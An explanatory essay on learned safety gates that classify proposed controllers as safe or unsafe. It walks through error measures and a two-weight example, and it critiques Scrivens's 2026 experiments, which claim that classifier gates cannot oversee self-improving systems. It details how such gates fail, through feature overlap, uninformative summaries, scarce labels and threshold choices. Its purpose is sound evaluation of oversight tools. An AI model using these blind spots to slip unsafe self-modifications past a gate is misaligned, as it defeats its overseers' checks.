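# How well learned safety classifiers for controllers generalise: features, model capacity and training-set size

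## What a learned safety gate does and how its errors are counted

A learned safety gate is a classifier that takes a description of a controller and predicts whether that controller is safe to run. A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions, such as a thermostat's rule for switching a boiler or a small neural network that reads a robot arm's joint angles and sets its motors. Engineers, or a search program working for them, usually need several versions to get such a rule right, and each version must be checked before it runs on the machine. The gate does this check with little computation. Its error rate on controllers outside its training set depends on its inputs, how flexible the classifier is, how many labelled controllers it was trained on, and how its builder chose them.

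Each controller has a fixed form and a set of adjustable numbers, written θ. These may be three or four gains in a classical controller, or all the weights and biases in a neural network, often hundreds or thousands. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, trained networks to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step, because a network is simple enough to evaluate on a small embedded chip. A proposal is any new θ considered for use, whether it comes from retraining, a random change to a controller already in service, or a tuning procedure. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies in which a tuning procedure used a statistical model of earlier trials to choose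 the next θ to try on real hardware.

The safety oracle, a reference test such as a fixed set of simulations, determines whether a proposal counts as safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, assumes that the oracle requires exhaustive simulation or formal proof and that the gate needs fewer resources. The oracle also limits what a gate can achieve. If the simulations leave out icy roads, a gate that always agrees with the oracle can still pass controllers that skid on ice.

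Oracle calls vary a good deal in the time, computation and risk they involve. In the simulated robot experiment that Scrivens (2026) reports in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, one call took 410 milliseconds. Checking a thousand proposals would then take about seven minutes, so a gate may not be worthwhile. The case for a gate is stronger with detailed simulators. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, start from a fixed budget of simulations because each high-fidelity run may be computationally demanding. The case is strongest on physical machines, where testing a bad proposal can cause damage. In the tutorial example of Stenger and colleagues, a cart that balances a pole, one trial lasts 30 seconds, and an unstable setting may force the operator to stop early to prevent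 damage. A rule that screens out bad proposals beforehand is useful there even if the time spent on testing doesn't matter.

A gate is a rule that takes little compute and accepts or rejects each proposed controller without calling the oracle. It need not involve learning. A ball verifier, for instance, accepts a controller only if its parameters lie within a computed distance of a controller already shown to be safe. To build a learned gate, someone runs the oracle on a number of controllers and records the verdicts. A feature map φ converts each controller into the classifier's numerical inputs, which may be summary statistics, the raw weights or a record of the controller's behaviour. The classifier then trains on the pairs of features and verdicts. For each new proposal θ, the gate computes φ(θ), turns it into a score, and accepts the proposal if the score exceeds a threshold.

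### Whole controllers and single states

Much of the literature on learned safety studies a different kind of classifier, one that judges the current situation while the controller is running. A safety critic, as *Learning to be Safe* (2020) defines it, estimates the probability that a robot will fail later if it takes a given action in a given state. Ordinary supervised learning would be enough to predict failures one step ahead. To predict more distant failures, the critic learns by dynamic programming, which carries the failure signal back from later steps to earlier ones. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately biases the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and the robot takes an action only if the estimate for that action is below a threshold.

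A control barrier function serves a similar purpose but works differently. It is a function of the state that marks out a safe region and restricts the control input so that the system stays inside. Where engineers cannot derive one by hand, they can learn one from data, such as expert demonstrations. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) lists a separate body of work on whether learned barrier functions are reliable. In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) sampled states near an obstacle and labelled each +1 or −1 according to whether the optimisation problem that yields the control input still had a solution. They trained a classifier on these states and imposed its boundary as a further barrier. The two approaches have since become similar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon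 Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic whose output also serves as a barrier, paired with a shield that alters the proposed action as little as possible.

All of these decide repeatedly during a run, whereas a controller-level gate decides once, before the run starts. The unit of error is therefore larger, because one wrong acceptance puts an unsafe controller in charge for as long as it stays in use. Labels are also scarcer for a gate. A run of 200 steps can yield 200 labelled states, though these are closely related, but at most one labelled controller. The amount of data a state-level filter needed is therefore a poor guide to how many labelled controllers a gate needs.

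Arguments about what any classifier can do with given inputs carry over much better. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that judge an action from a latent, a compressed code that a neural network computes from camera images and other sensor readings. Two states with the same latent get the same decision for the same action, whatever classifier is used. If one state is safe and the other is not, the filter is wrong about one of them. This reasoning does not depend on the inputs being states, so it also holds for two controllers with equal feature values φ(θ).

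A smaller literature covers controller-level classifiers. Tuning methods that must cope with crashes sometimes include a classifier that flags parameter settings likely to fail, and Stenger and colleagues describe several. These classifiers have a less strict purpose than a safety gate. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), in which a four-legged robot learns to jump, considers only problems where failure is "undesired but not catastrophic", so a failed trial still provides useful data. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) describes a network that predicts the total reward a controller will earn from an encoding of the controller, without the state as input. Applying a threshold to that prediction would make the network a gate.

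The work of Quindlen and colleagues falls in between. They fix one controller and classify operating conditions, such as an aircraft's mass, by whether the controller meets its requirements under them. (Their θ stands for these conditions, unlike in the other papers.) The labels come from simulations and each one covers a whole trajectory, so the statistical problem is close to that of a gate.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

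Suppose a gate's builder holds out 1,000 proposals from the classifier's training, runs both the gate and the oracle on each, and tallies the results. The figures here are invented.

| Oracle's verdict | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The unsafe share q is the fraction of all proposals that are unsafe, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The false acceptance rate δ is the share of unsafe proposals that the gate accepts, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The true acceptance rate is the share of safe proposals that the gate accepts, here 940 out of 950, or 98.9%. It is usually abbreviated TPR, for true positive rate, with "safe" as the positive class. Papers use different names for these errors. Quindlen and colleagues call an unsafe case labelled safe a false positive, while Mootz and colleagues call it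 a miss and use "refusals" for 1 − TPR, the share of safe proposals that the gate rejects.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The gate in the table got 960 of its 1,000 verdicts right, which is 96% and sounds respectable. Yet it let through more than half of the unsafe controllers. A gate that accepted everything would score 95%. The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of the other quantities:

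accuracy = (1 − q) × TPR + q × (1 − δ)

When q is small, the second term hardly counts, and δ is in the second term.

Most proposals can also be unsafe. In Scrivens's experiment, only about 19% of random changes to a safe controller left it safe, so q was about 0.81. If the gate from the table received that mix of proposals with its δ and TPR unchanged, its accuracy would drop from 96% to 51%. A gate that rejected everything would score 81% but be useless. About 72% of the controllers accepted by the gate from the table would be unsafe, compared with 3% before. Accuracy is therefore not very informative without q, and a builder should report δ and TPR separately. The product q × δ also matters because it is the chance that the next proposal is unsafe and gets through. That chance is 3% in the table, and the risk accumulates over a long run of decisions.

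Either rate is easy to satisfy alone, since rejecting every proposal gives δ = 0 and accepting every proposal gives TPR = 1. Raising the threshold on the score can lower both δ and TPR but can't raise either. The better the classifier separates safe controllers from unsafe ones, the less TPR it loses to reach a given δ. Builders can also make this trade-off during training. Quindlen and colleagues regard rejecting a safe case as much more acceptable than accepting an unsafe one, and they penalise the second error more heavily when they fit the classifier, which may lead to more refusals.

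Training accuracy is the share of right verdicts on the controllers that the classifier learned from. Test error is the share of wrong verdicts on new controllers, which it did not learn from. δ and TPR are also rates on new controllers unless marked otherwise. High training accuracy does not guarantee low test error. For example, a gate that stores every training controller with its label and accepts anything not in the store has 100% training accuracy, but its δ on new controllers is also 100%. A large neural network trained on a few hundred examples can behave somewhat like this gate. Scrivens reports a network with 100% training accuracy that accepted unsafe controllers in testing.

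### A controller with two weights

An example small enough to work by hand helps to keep these quantities apart. Let x(t) be the distance of some device from its target at step t, and let it obey

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

where u is the controller's action. With no action the distance grows by 20% at every step. The controller is about the smallest neural network there is: one hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w₁, the output multiplies the result by a second weight w₂, and the sign is reversed, so that u = −w₁w₂x. Karg and Lucia treat linear systems of this general kind, with full-sized networks as controllers.

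Substituting the action into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − w₁w₂)x(t). Each step multiplies the distance by the same factor, so the distance shrinks towards zero exactly when that factor is between −1 and 1, which means w₁w₂ is between 0.2 and 2.2. With a product of 1, the factor is 0.2 and the device settles almost at once. With a product of 0.1, the correction is too weak, so the factor is 1.1 and the distance slowly grows. With a product of 2.5, the correction is too strong and the device overshoots the target by more each time. The oracle is a simulation that starts at x = 1, runs for 50 steps, and returns "safe" if the device ends nearer the target than it began. The simulation and the formula always agree for this system, so any wrong verdict is an error by the gate and not the oracle.

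The safe controllers form two curved bands when w₁ is plotted against w₂. Both weights are positive in one band and negative in the other, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce identical actions. The controller (0, 0) is halfway between those two safe controllers, but it does nothing and is unsafe.

Now suppose the proposed controllers have both weights spread evenly between −2 and 2. About 34% of them are safe, so q is about 0.66. A crude gate that accepts a controller whenever both weights are positive would accept all of one safe band and none of the other, so its TPR is 50%. It would also accept the unsafe controllers around the first band, which are about 12% of all the unsafe ones. Its accuracy is 75%, which is not enough to work out either of the other two rates.

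### Four sources of test error

A learned gate can go wrong on new controllers for four reasons, and the two-weight system has room for all of them.

The first cause of error is overlap in the features. If φ reports only the length of the weight vector, the safe controller (1, 1) and the unsafe controller (1, −1) both map to √2, and no classifier using only that number can separate them. A classifier may also be too simple for the boundary. For example, a single straight line across the sheet cannot accept the safe controllers (1, 1) and (−1, −1) without also accepting the unsafe controller (0, 0), which lies between them. Even with a flexible classifier, too few labels leave the boundary uncertain, because twenty labelled controllers scattered over the sheet are compatible with many different boundaries. The proposals may also differ from the training data. A gate trained on weights between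 −2 and 2 might receive the controller (3, 3), whose product of 9 is far outside the safe range, but the training data contained no labels in that region.

State-level filters provide an example of the last of these. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden zones. When asked to predict a drive into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump out of it to a safe spot. A filter relying on such predictions would have rated the drive as safe.

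## An experiment with eighteen gates on a 240-parameter controller

Few published experiments train a gate on whole controllers and then count the unsafe ones it lets through. Scrivens reported one in March 2026, in the same paper as the 410-millisecond oracle call above. Scrivens tested eighteen classifier configurations on random changes to a small neural network, and all of them failed two conditions that Scrivens calls necessary for safe self-improvement. Scrivens concludes that classifier-based gates cannot reliably oversee a system that improves over hundreds of steps, but the figures show only that these gates discriminated poorly. It is hard to tell from the experiment which of the four sources of error was responsible, and a far better gate would also have failed the two conditions.

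### The task, the controller and the proposals

The controller must steer a point mass across a plane from a start to a target without hitting obstacles. The oracle simulates the controller on a fixed list of start and target pairs and labels it safe if the point avoids the obstacles on all of them.

The controller is a liquid time-constant network, a type of recurrent neural network. Its units feed their activity back into one another, and each has a time constant that sets how quickly it reacts. The 12 units have 144 recurrent weights, 12 time constants and 12 biases. Another 72 weights carry signals in and out, for a total of 240 parameters.

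Scrivens makes a proposal by adding to each parameter a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The classifier experiments used values of σ between 0.01 and 0.2. With 240 parameters, the length of the change is nearly always close to σ√240, which is about 0.15 when σ is 0.01 and 3.1 when σ is 0.2. Proposals made from the same controller with the same σ are therefore nearly all about the same distance from it and differ mainly in direction, so a gate has to learn which directions are dangerous.

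The low share of safe proposals makes this harder. If 19% of the labelled controllers were safe, as among the random changes described earlier, a set of 300 labels would contain about 57 safe examples and a set of 1,000 about 190.

### The gates

Scrivens began with three gates designed for the task. Two are small neural networks with 32 hidden units, trained for 50 passes over their data. The third uses a control barrier function with a margin of 0.3, and each round of refinement adds 40 adversarial samples, chosen to expose its mistakes. One of the three gates was retrained during the run and rejected every proposal after step 42. This can happen when most of a gate's training examples are labelled unsafe, because rejecting everything then gives high accuracy, though other causes are possible.

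Five standard classifiers followed, each trained on 300 labels:

- logistic regression, which accepts when a weighted sum of the inputs is large enough;
- a linear support vector machine, which also draws a flat boundary but places it as far as it can from the nearest examples;
- k-nearest neighbours, here a vote among the five most similar labelled controllers;
- a random forest of 50 decision trees, each at most five questions deep;
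- a Gaussian Bayes classifier, which fits one normal distribution to the safe controllers and another to the unsafe ones, then picks the likelier class.

The feature map for the gates has 13 numbers. Four are the overall sizes of the input, recurrent and output weight matrices and of the bias vector. Another is the spectral radius of the recurrent matrix, which indicates whether activity inside the network tends to grow or fade. The remaining eight are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the time constants, and the same four statistics for all the parameters together. Scrivens does not name a feature map when describing the 300-label runs, but those classifiers very probably used these 13 numbers, since Scrivens describes no other inputs for them.

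For the larger set of 1,000 labels, Scrivens used three feature maps: the 13 summaries, the 240 raw parameters, and both together (253 inputs). Scrivens also added a deep multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and trained it for 300 passes. This stage had fifteen configurations. These and the three task-specific gates add up to the headline count of eighteen, so that count seems to exclude the five 300-label runs.

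| Stage | Parameters per controller | Training labels | What the classifier saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, five baselines | 240 | 300 | Probably 13 summaries |
| Point mass, fifteen configurations | 240 | 1,000 | 13 summaries, 240 raw parameters, or both |
| Three simulated robots | 496, 1,408 and 1,824 | 500 | Features of the controllers |
| Synthetic data | No controller | 1,000 | 50 random numbers |

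### What the totals can mean

Scrivens reports the total false and true acceptances for each configuration. The deep MLP on raw weights reached 100% training accuracy, which is unsurprising for a network with about 41,000 parameters and only 1,000 labels to fit. In testing, it made 52 false acceptances and 66 true acceptances in total.

Scrivens does not explain what these totals count. They may be rates added up over 200 steps, in which case δ averaged 52/200, or 26%, and TPR averaged 66/200, or 33%. They may instead be counts of controllers, in which case the gate accepted 66 safe controllers and 52 unsafe ones, so between 66 and 148 of the 200 proposals were safe. The rates would then depend on the exact number.

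| Quantity for the deep MLP | If the totals are summed rates | If the totals are counts |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate δ | 26% | At least 39% |
| True acceptance rate (TPR) | 33% | Between 45% and 100% |
| Unsafe share of accepted controllers | About 77%, if 81% of proposals are unsafe | 44% |

The evidence is mixed on whether these figures are counts or sums of rates. In one row, false and true acceptances sum to exactly 200, as counts would if the gate accepted all 200 proposals. But the rows for HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, sum to more than 200, which is impossible for counts over 200 steps. The count reading also conflicts with the 19% figure. At that rate, 200 proposals would include about 38 safe controllers, but the MLP accepted 66, so safe proposals would have to have been more common in this run. In the companion theory paper, Scrivens reports a simulated gate whose false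 acceptances over 200 steps total 41.17. That total must be a sum of rates because it is not a whole number, and Scrivens may have used the same convention here.

On the rate reading, the MLP was close to useless. With this gate, 77% of the controllers put into service would be unsafe, compared with 81% without any gate. If the scores of safe and unsafe controllers follow two normal curves of equal width, these rates imply that the gate would score a random safe controller above a random unsafe one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

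Under the count reading, the gate's performance depends on how many of the 200 proposals were safe. If 112 were safe, the gate did no better than chance, with both rates at 59%. If 100 were safe, TPR was 66% and δ was 52%, a modest preference for safe controllers. TPR would be high only if hardly more than 66 were safe, and even then the gate let through 39% of the unsafe controllers. Near-chance performance is more likely under either reading. Whatever the share of safe proposals, the gate accepted at least a quarter of the unsafe controllers despite its perfect training score.

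### From 300 labels to 1,000

In Scrivens's results, false and true acceptances both rose for all five classifier families when the training set grew from 300 to 1,000 labels. This does not imply that the additional data made the gates more dangerous, or that data makes no difference.

When a gate accepts more of both the safe and the unsafe controllers, the usual cause is a lower threshold. Suppose a gate's scores for the two classes differ on average by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With a strict threshold, it accepts 10% of unsafe controllers and 14% of safe ones. With a looser threshold, it accepts 30% and 37%. Both rates are much higher, but the gate's ability to tell safe controllers from unsafe ones has not changed.

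A classifier can become more permissive even if its threshold stays fixed. Most classifiers accept a proposal by default when the estimated probability of "safe" exceeds one half. If the larger training set contained a greater share of safe controllers, the estimates would rise and more proposals, both safe and unsafe, would pass. Because other settings also changed between the two stages, it is unclear whether this happened, and the two results cannot be treated as a learning curve.

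A threshold sweep measures δ and TPR at many thresholds on the same held-out controllers. Scrivens reports results for the point-mass classifiers only at their natural thresholds, so a reader cannot tell whether a stricter threshold would have made any of them a usable gate. Scrivens also reports no accuracy on held-out controllers to compare with the 100% accuracy in training.

### Three larger controllers

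Scrivens repeated the test on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics, and every classifier failed there too. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, Swimmer is a chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. The controllers had 496, 1,408 and 1,824 parameters.

These runs are harder for a classifier. Each used 500 labelled controllers, so Swimmer and HalfCheetah had fewer labels than parameters, while the larger point-mass set had about four labels per parameter. Poor results here may be due as much to a shortage of labels as to classification itself.

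"Safe" also has a different meaning in the HalfCheetah experiment. Scrivens set the cut-off at the 70th percentile, about −245.3, which appears to be a score for how well the robot runs. If so, an "unsafe" controller runs poorly but is not necessarily dangerous. Scrivens chose σ by a search, and 61% of proposals were safe. That share is much higher than on the point-mass task, so raw totals from the two experiments are not comparable. Each label comes from ten episodes of 500 steps, so a controller close to the cut-off could receive a different label on a second evaluation unless the starting positions were fixed.

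Scrivens reports that the classifiers reached between 36% and 58% of a theoretical ceiling on TPR. The ceiling comes from the theory paper, where Scrivens shows that TPR cannot exceed C × δ^β, with C and β fixed by how different the two classes are. For two normal distributions that nearly coincide, the paper's choice of constants gives C ≈ 2.72 and β just below 1, so the ceiling is about 2.7 times δ. A gate that accepts controllers at random has a TPR equal to δ, which is about 37% of that ceiling. If Scrivens computed the ceiling for these experiments in the same way, a gate at the bottom of the reported range does no better than random acceptance, and one at the top accepts safe controllers about 1.6 times as often as unsafe ones.

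### Whether overlap explains the failures

Scrivens attributes the failures to overlap between safe and unsafe controllers, which would mean that no classifier could have done much better. Neither of the two pieces of evidence on this is strong.

One is the measured separation, written Δs. It is the distance between the average safe controller and the average unsafe controller in feature space, divided by the spread of the features. Scrivens cites values between 0.059 and 0.091 on three physical systems as confirmation of overlap. Values that low mean that the two averages almost coincide, but two groups with the same average can still be perfectly separable. For example, the two safe bands of the two-weight controllers described earlier lie symmetrically about the origin, so the safe controllers average (0, 0). The unsafe ones do too, so Δs is zero, yet the limits on w₁w₂ separate the two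 groups without error.

The measurement also has a statistical problem. HalfCheetah had a Δs of 0.062. If Scrivens measured it on the 500 labelled controllers, of which about 305 were safe and 195 unsafe, the standard error of the difference in means on even one feature is √(1/305 + 1/195), or about 0.09 standard deviations. The reported value is smaller than that, so it is consistent with no difference in means, and it doesn't measure any other kind of difference.

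The other piece of evidence is the Gaussian Bayes classifier, which Scrivens labels "optimal Bayes". A true Bayes classifier uses the exact distribution of each class and makes the fewest errors possible on those features, so its failure would prove that the classes overlap. The classifier in the experiment used normal distributions fitted to labelled examples. It is optimal only if both classes are normally distributed and the estimates are accurate.

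The estimates can hardly have been accurate. A normal distribution over 13 features has 13 means and 91 separate variances and covariances, so the method would have to estimate 104 numbers from a set of 57 safe examples. With 240 raw parameters, each class would have 28,920 variances and covariances. The covariance matrix from 190 safe examples would not be invertible, and the method would not run without some artificial correction. The normality assumption is also doubtful. The proposals come from a normal distribution, but the oracle splits them into safe and unsafe groups, and neither group will generally be normally distributed.

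Overlap, in the sense used here, cannot explain why the deep MLP accepted unsafe controllers on raw weights. If the oracle's simulations are fixed, it gives each set of parameters a single label, so two controllers with identical inputs to the classifier are the same controller and have the same label. The cause must have been something else, most likely too few labels for 240 inputs.

### A synthetic test with known overlap

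Scrivens ran an experiment without any controllers to see whether the classifiers would succeed if the classes were better separated. Each "proposal" was a list of 50 random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero if the proposal was unsafe, or with its centre shifted by a chosen distance Δs if it was safe. The classifiers were trained on 1,000 examples and evaluated on 5,000, at separations up to 2.0. All of them failed, including the best possible test.

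It is possible to write that best test down exactly. By a result of Neyman and Pearson from 1933, no rule beats one that ranks cases by how much likelier they are under "safe" than under "unsafe". For two normal distributions of equal spread, this amounts to measuring how far a proposal lies along the line from the unsafe centre to the safe centre. Unsafe proposals have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and safe ones have mean Δs and the same standard deviation. If the gate accepts every score above a threshold t, then δ is the chance that an unsafe score exceeds t, and TPR is the chance that a safe one does. Eliminating t gives

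TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δs)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Scrivens considers a run of N = 500 proposals with a risk budget of B = 1, which is the total of the false acceptance rates over the run. Spread evenly, this allows a δ of 1/500, or 0.2%, at each step. Adding up the best attainable TPR over 500 steps gives a ceiling that Scrivens writes as U*. The formula yields these values:

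| Separation Δs | Best TPR at δ = 0.2% | Ceiling U* over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 95 |

The last row agrees with the ceiling of 95.0 that Scrivens reports. Many engineers would be glad to have the gate in that row. If half of the 500 proposals were safe, it would accept about 47 safe controllers and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

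The synthetic test helps measure how much overlap limits a classifier when overlap exists, but it cannot show that real controllers overlap, because the two normal distributions overlap by design at every separation. At small Δs, the learned classifiers also have to both find the direction that separates the classes and apply the best threshold along it. With 500 examples of each class, sampling error alone shifts the estimated difference between the two 50-dimensional averages by about 0.45, so a classifier can barely find the right direction if the true difference is 0.1. In the theory paper, Scrivens trained four classifiers on 50,000 synthetic samples and set each to six values of δ. They reached between 52% and 94% of the theoretical ceiling. The larger sample and controlled thresholds make those runs a fairer test of what a trained classifier can achieve, but they did not use controllers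 either.

### What counted as a failure

The eighteen failures follow from how Scrivens defines success, so they are not eighteen separate pieces of evidence. A gate passes only if, over an endless run, its false acceptance rates add up to a finite total while its true acceptance rates add up to infinity. A fixed gate facing a steady stream of similar proposals has the same false acceptance rate, δ, at every step. If δ is even slightly above zero, the total grows without limit and the gate fails.

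A gate that accepted one unsafe controller in a billion would therefore receive the same verdict as the deep MLP, and so would the best possible test in the last row of the table. The retrained gate failed for the opposite reason, because a gate that rejects everything stops adding to the total of true acceptances. To pass, a gate would need a δ of exactly zero while still accepting safe controllers, or a δ that shrank quickly enough during the run. Scrivens also has a theorem that rules this out for classifiers under certain assumptions, including overlap. If the theorem applies, the experiment was not needed to establish the failures. Whether or not it applies, the verdict on a fixed gate doesn't indicate how good the gate is.

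Scrivens partly concedes this in the theory paper, which says that a classifier may be useful enough over a short deployment, say up to 100 proposals with a generous risk budget. There, "impossibility" means that a classifier cannot meet both conditions at once, not that it is useless. For someone choosing a gate, δ and TPR on held-out controllers matter far more than the pass or fail verdict, and the experiment is weakest on those figures.

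### Repetition and outside checks

Scrivens ran the classifier experiments with only one random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a run, so the results have no error range and chance could have affected them. Several experiments on the ball verifier, the paper's preferred alternative, have five seeds and an error range. If the deep MLP's totals are counts, 56% of the controllers it accepted were safe, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 65%. With this much uncertainty, a difference of a few acceptances between classifiers means very little.

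Scrivens lists a separate script for each experiment and estimates that running them all would take two to three hours on one rented graphics processor. But the public record of the first version, dated 26 March 2026, contains only a PDF, with no code. The full synthetic results, which have 24 rows, are in the experiment logs and not in the paper. Scrivens is an independent researcher and the only author of both preprints. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version, independent replication or detailed critique of either.

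Floyd's *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, a newsletter essay about evaluating AI systems, nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that a larger classifier is "the wrong category of object" for a safety gate. Floyd draws on the abstract and does not examine the tables. He also refers to "large-scale experiments", which fits the test of the ball verifier, which Scrivens tried on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, but not the classifier tests, which used at most 1,000 training labels and controllers with at most 1,824 parameters.

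## Choosing what the classifier sees of a controller

Scrivens attributes the eighteen failures to overlap between safe and unsafe controllers, but whether controllers overlap depends on the feature map φ that the builder picks. The same set of controllers can be impossible to separate with one feature map and easy to separate with another. The main options are summary statistics of the weights, the raw weights, the controller's actions at a few chosen inputs, and a record of a short simulated run.

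### Four descriptions of the two-weight controller

The two-weight controller described earlier multiplies the distance x by 1.2 − w₁w₂ at every step and is safe when w₁w₂ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. Five examples show what information each description of the controller keeps.

| Raw weights (w₁, w₂) | Oracle's verdict | Length of the weight vector | Action at x = 1 | Distance after three steps from x = 1 |
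|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Safe | 1.41 | −1 | 0.008 |
| (−1, −1) | Safe | 1.41 | −1 | 0.008 |
| (2, 0.5) | Safe | 2.06 | −1 | 0.008 |
| (√2, 0) | Unsafe | 1.41 | 0 | 1.73 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Unsafe | 2.12 | −2.25 | 1.16 |

The length of the weight vector, a summary statistic, is the same for the safe controller (1, 1) and the unsafe controller (√2, 0). More data would not help, because every safe controller has an unsafe counterpart of the same length. Reversing the sign of one weight produces this counterpart, since it makes the positive product of the weights negative without changing the length. If the proposals have weights spread evenly between −2 and 2, at least half of the controllers of any given length are unsafe. The most accurate gate that uses length alone therefore rejects every proposal, including the 34% that are safe.

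The raw weights are enough for a perfect gate, but the classifier has to learn from examples that safety depends on their product. The action at x = 1 makes this much easier because it equals −w₁w₂. A gate that accepts actions between −2.2 and −0.2 makes no errors, and a modest number of labels would locate those two limits closely. The three-step run also allows a perfect gate, since the distance ends below 1 exactly when the controller is safe.

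The choice of input also matters. Every controller of this form outputs zero at x = 0, so its action there is useless as a feature. One well-chosen input is enough here only because the action is proportional to x. If the hidden unit were a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, the controller (1, 1) would still output −1 at x = 1 but would output 0 at x = −1. A device that started at x = −1 would then drift away by 20% a step. An oracle that tested both starting points would label this controller unsafe, so the gate would need the action at x = −1 as well.

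### What the summary statistics leave out

Scrivens's 13 summaries, described earlier, are four norms, a spectral radius, and four statistics each for the time constants and for all the parameters. Only 12 carry separate information, because the standard deviation of all the parameters can be calculated from the other summaries. Each norm is the square root of a sum of squared entries, so the four norms, together with the mean and standard deviation of the time constants, determine the sum of squares of all the parameters. That sum and the mean of all the parameters then determine their standard deviation.

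With only a few statistics like these as inputs, a simple classifier can learn from a few hundred labels. The statistics also allow comparisons between networks of different sizes, and the spectral radius is directly linked to behaviour.

Their weakness is that they ignore what each weight does. The point-mass controller has 24 output weights, 12 for each of the two components of the force on the robot. Swapping the two sets leaves all 13 statistics unchanged, but a controller that pushed the robot east now pushes it north, so the robot is very unlikely to avoid the same obstacles.

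A rough calculation shows how much information is lost by using the statistics instead of the raw weights. With σ = 0.01, each proposal is a small change to one controller, and to a first approximation each statistic responds only to the part of that change along one direction in weight space. The 12 separate statistics therefore capture at most 12 of the 240 directions. Suppose a proposal's safety depends on how far the change goes in a single direction that has no special relation to those 12. The statistics would then capture on average 12/240, or 5%, of the variance in that distance. If 19% of proposals are safe, the best possible classifier on these features would score a random safe controller above a random unsafe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier using the raw weights could reach 100%.

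The 61% figure is only a rough estimate, because the real safety boundary is probably curved and the spectral radius may be more informative than a random direction. Still, a gate built on these summaries could perform close to chance even with unlimited training data. A larger classifier would have the same 12 numbers to work with, so the natural remedy is to change the features.

### Raw weights and equivalent networks

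Raw weights fully specify a controller's behaviour, but many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* that this is true of any network with a hidden layer. They call weight changes that preserve behaviour symmetries, and the main ones are permutations of the hidden units and scalings of the weights.

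A permutation renumbers the hidden units. If units 3 and 7 swap positions, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same outputs, but the list of weights is different. Each point-mass controller has twelve hidden units, which can be ordered in 12! ways, so it has about 479 million equivalent versions.

Multiplying one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true of the two-weight controller, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) act identically. Tanh units, like those in the point-mass controller, cannot be rescaled this way, but their incoming and outgoing weights can change sign together. If all 12 units start from zero, these sign changes raise the number of equivalent versions to about two trillion.

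A standard classifier has no built-in link between these versions, so a label for one of them barely helps it classify the others. The controller (−1, −1) behaves exactly like (1, 1) but lies 2.83 away from it in weight space, while the unsafe controller (1.5, 1.5) is only 0.71 from (1, 1). A nearest-neighbour gate trained with (1, 1) labelled safe would therefore extend that label to (1.5, 1.5) more readily than to (−1, −1).

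This wastes many labels if the training set pools networks from separate training runs, because hidden unit 3 may compute something different in each. It probably wasted few in Scrivens's experiment, where every proposal was a modest random change to an existing controller and the hidden units mostly kept their functions. Equivalent versions therefore do not explain why the gates on raw weights failed there.

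A builder who pools separate networks can use some simple remedies. One is to add copies of each labelled controller to the training set with the hidden units renumbered, which requires no further oracle calls because the label stays the same. Another is to sort the hidden units by a fixed rule, such as the size of their biases, before passing them to the classifier. Sorting can be unstable, since a tiny change in one bias may reverse the order of two units with nearly equal biases.

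Scrivens added summary statistics to the raw weights in the 253-input configurations. Because these statistics are computed from the weights, adding them cannot reduce the best possible error. It can still help a simple classifier such as logistic regression, which cannot calculate a spectral radius from a weighted sum of matrix entries.

### Whether overlap is unavoidable

Overlap has an exact meaning. Let p(z) be the probability that a proposal with feature value z is safe. The most accurate gate accepts a proposal when p(z) is above one half, and its error rate is

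lowest possible error = average over proposals of min(p(z), 1 − p(z))

This is zero only if p(z) is 0 or 1 for almost every proposal. Where p(z) lies in between, the classes overlap and the gate must misclassify some proposals.

When the features are the raw weights, z = θ, and a deterministic oracle makes p(θ) either 1 or 0 for every controller. The lowest possible error is then zero, so a gate on raw weights that makes mistakes has failed to learn the boundary. Scrivens's oracles are deterministic because they use fixed random seeds.

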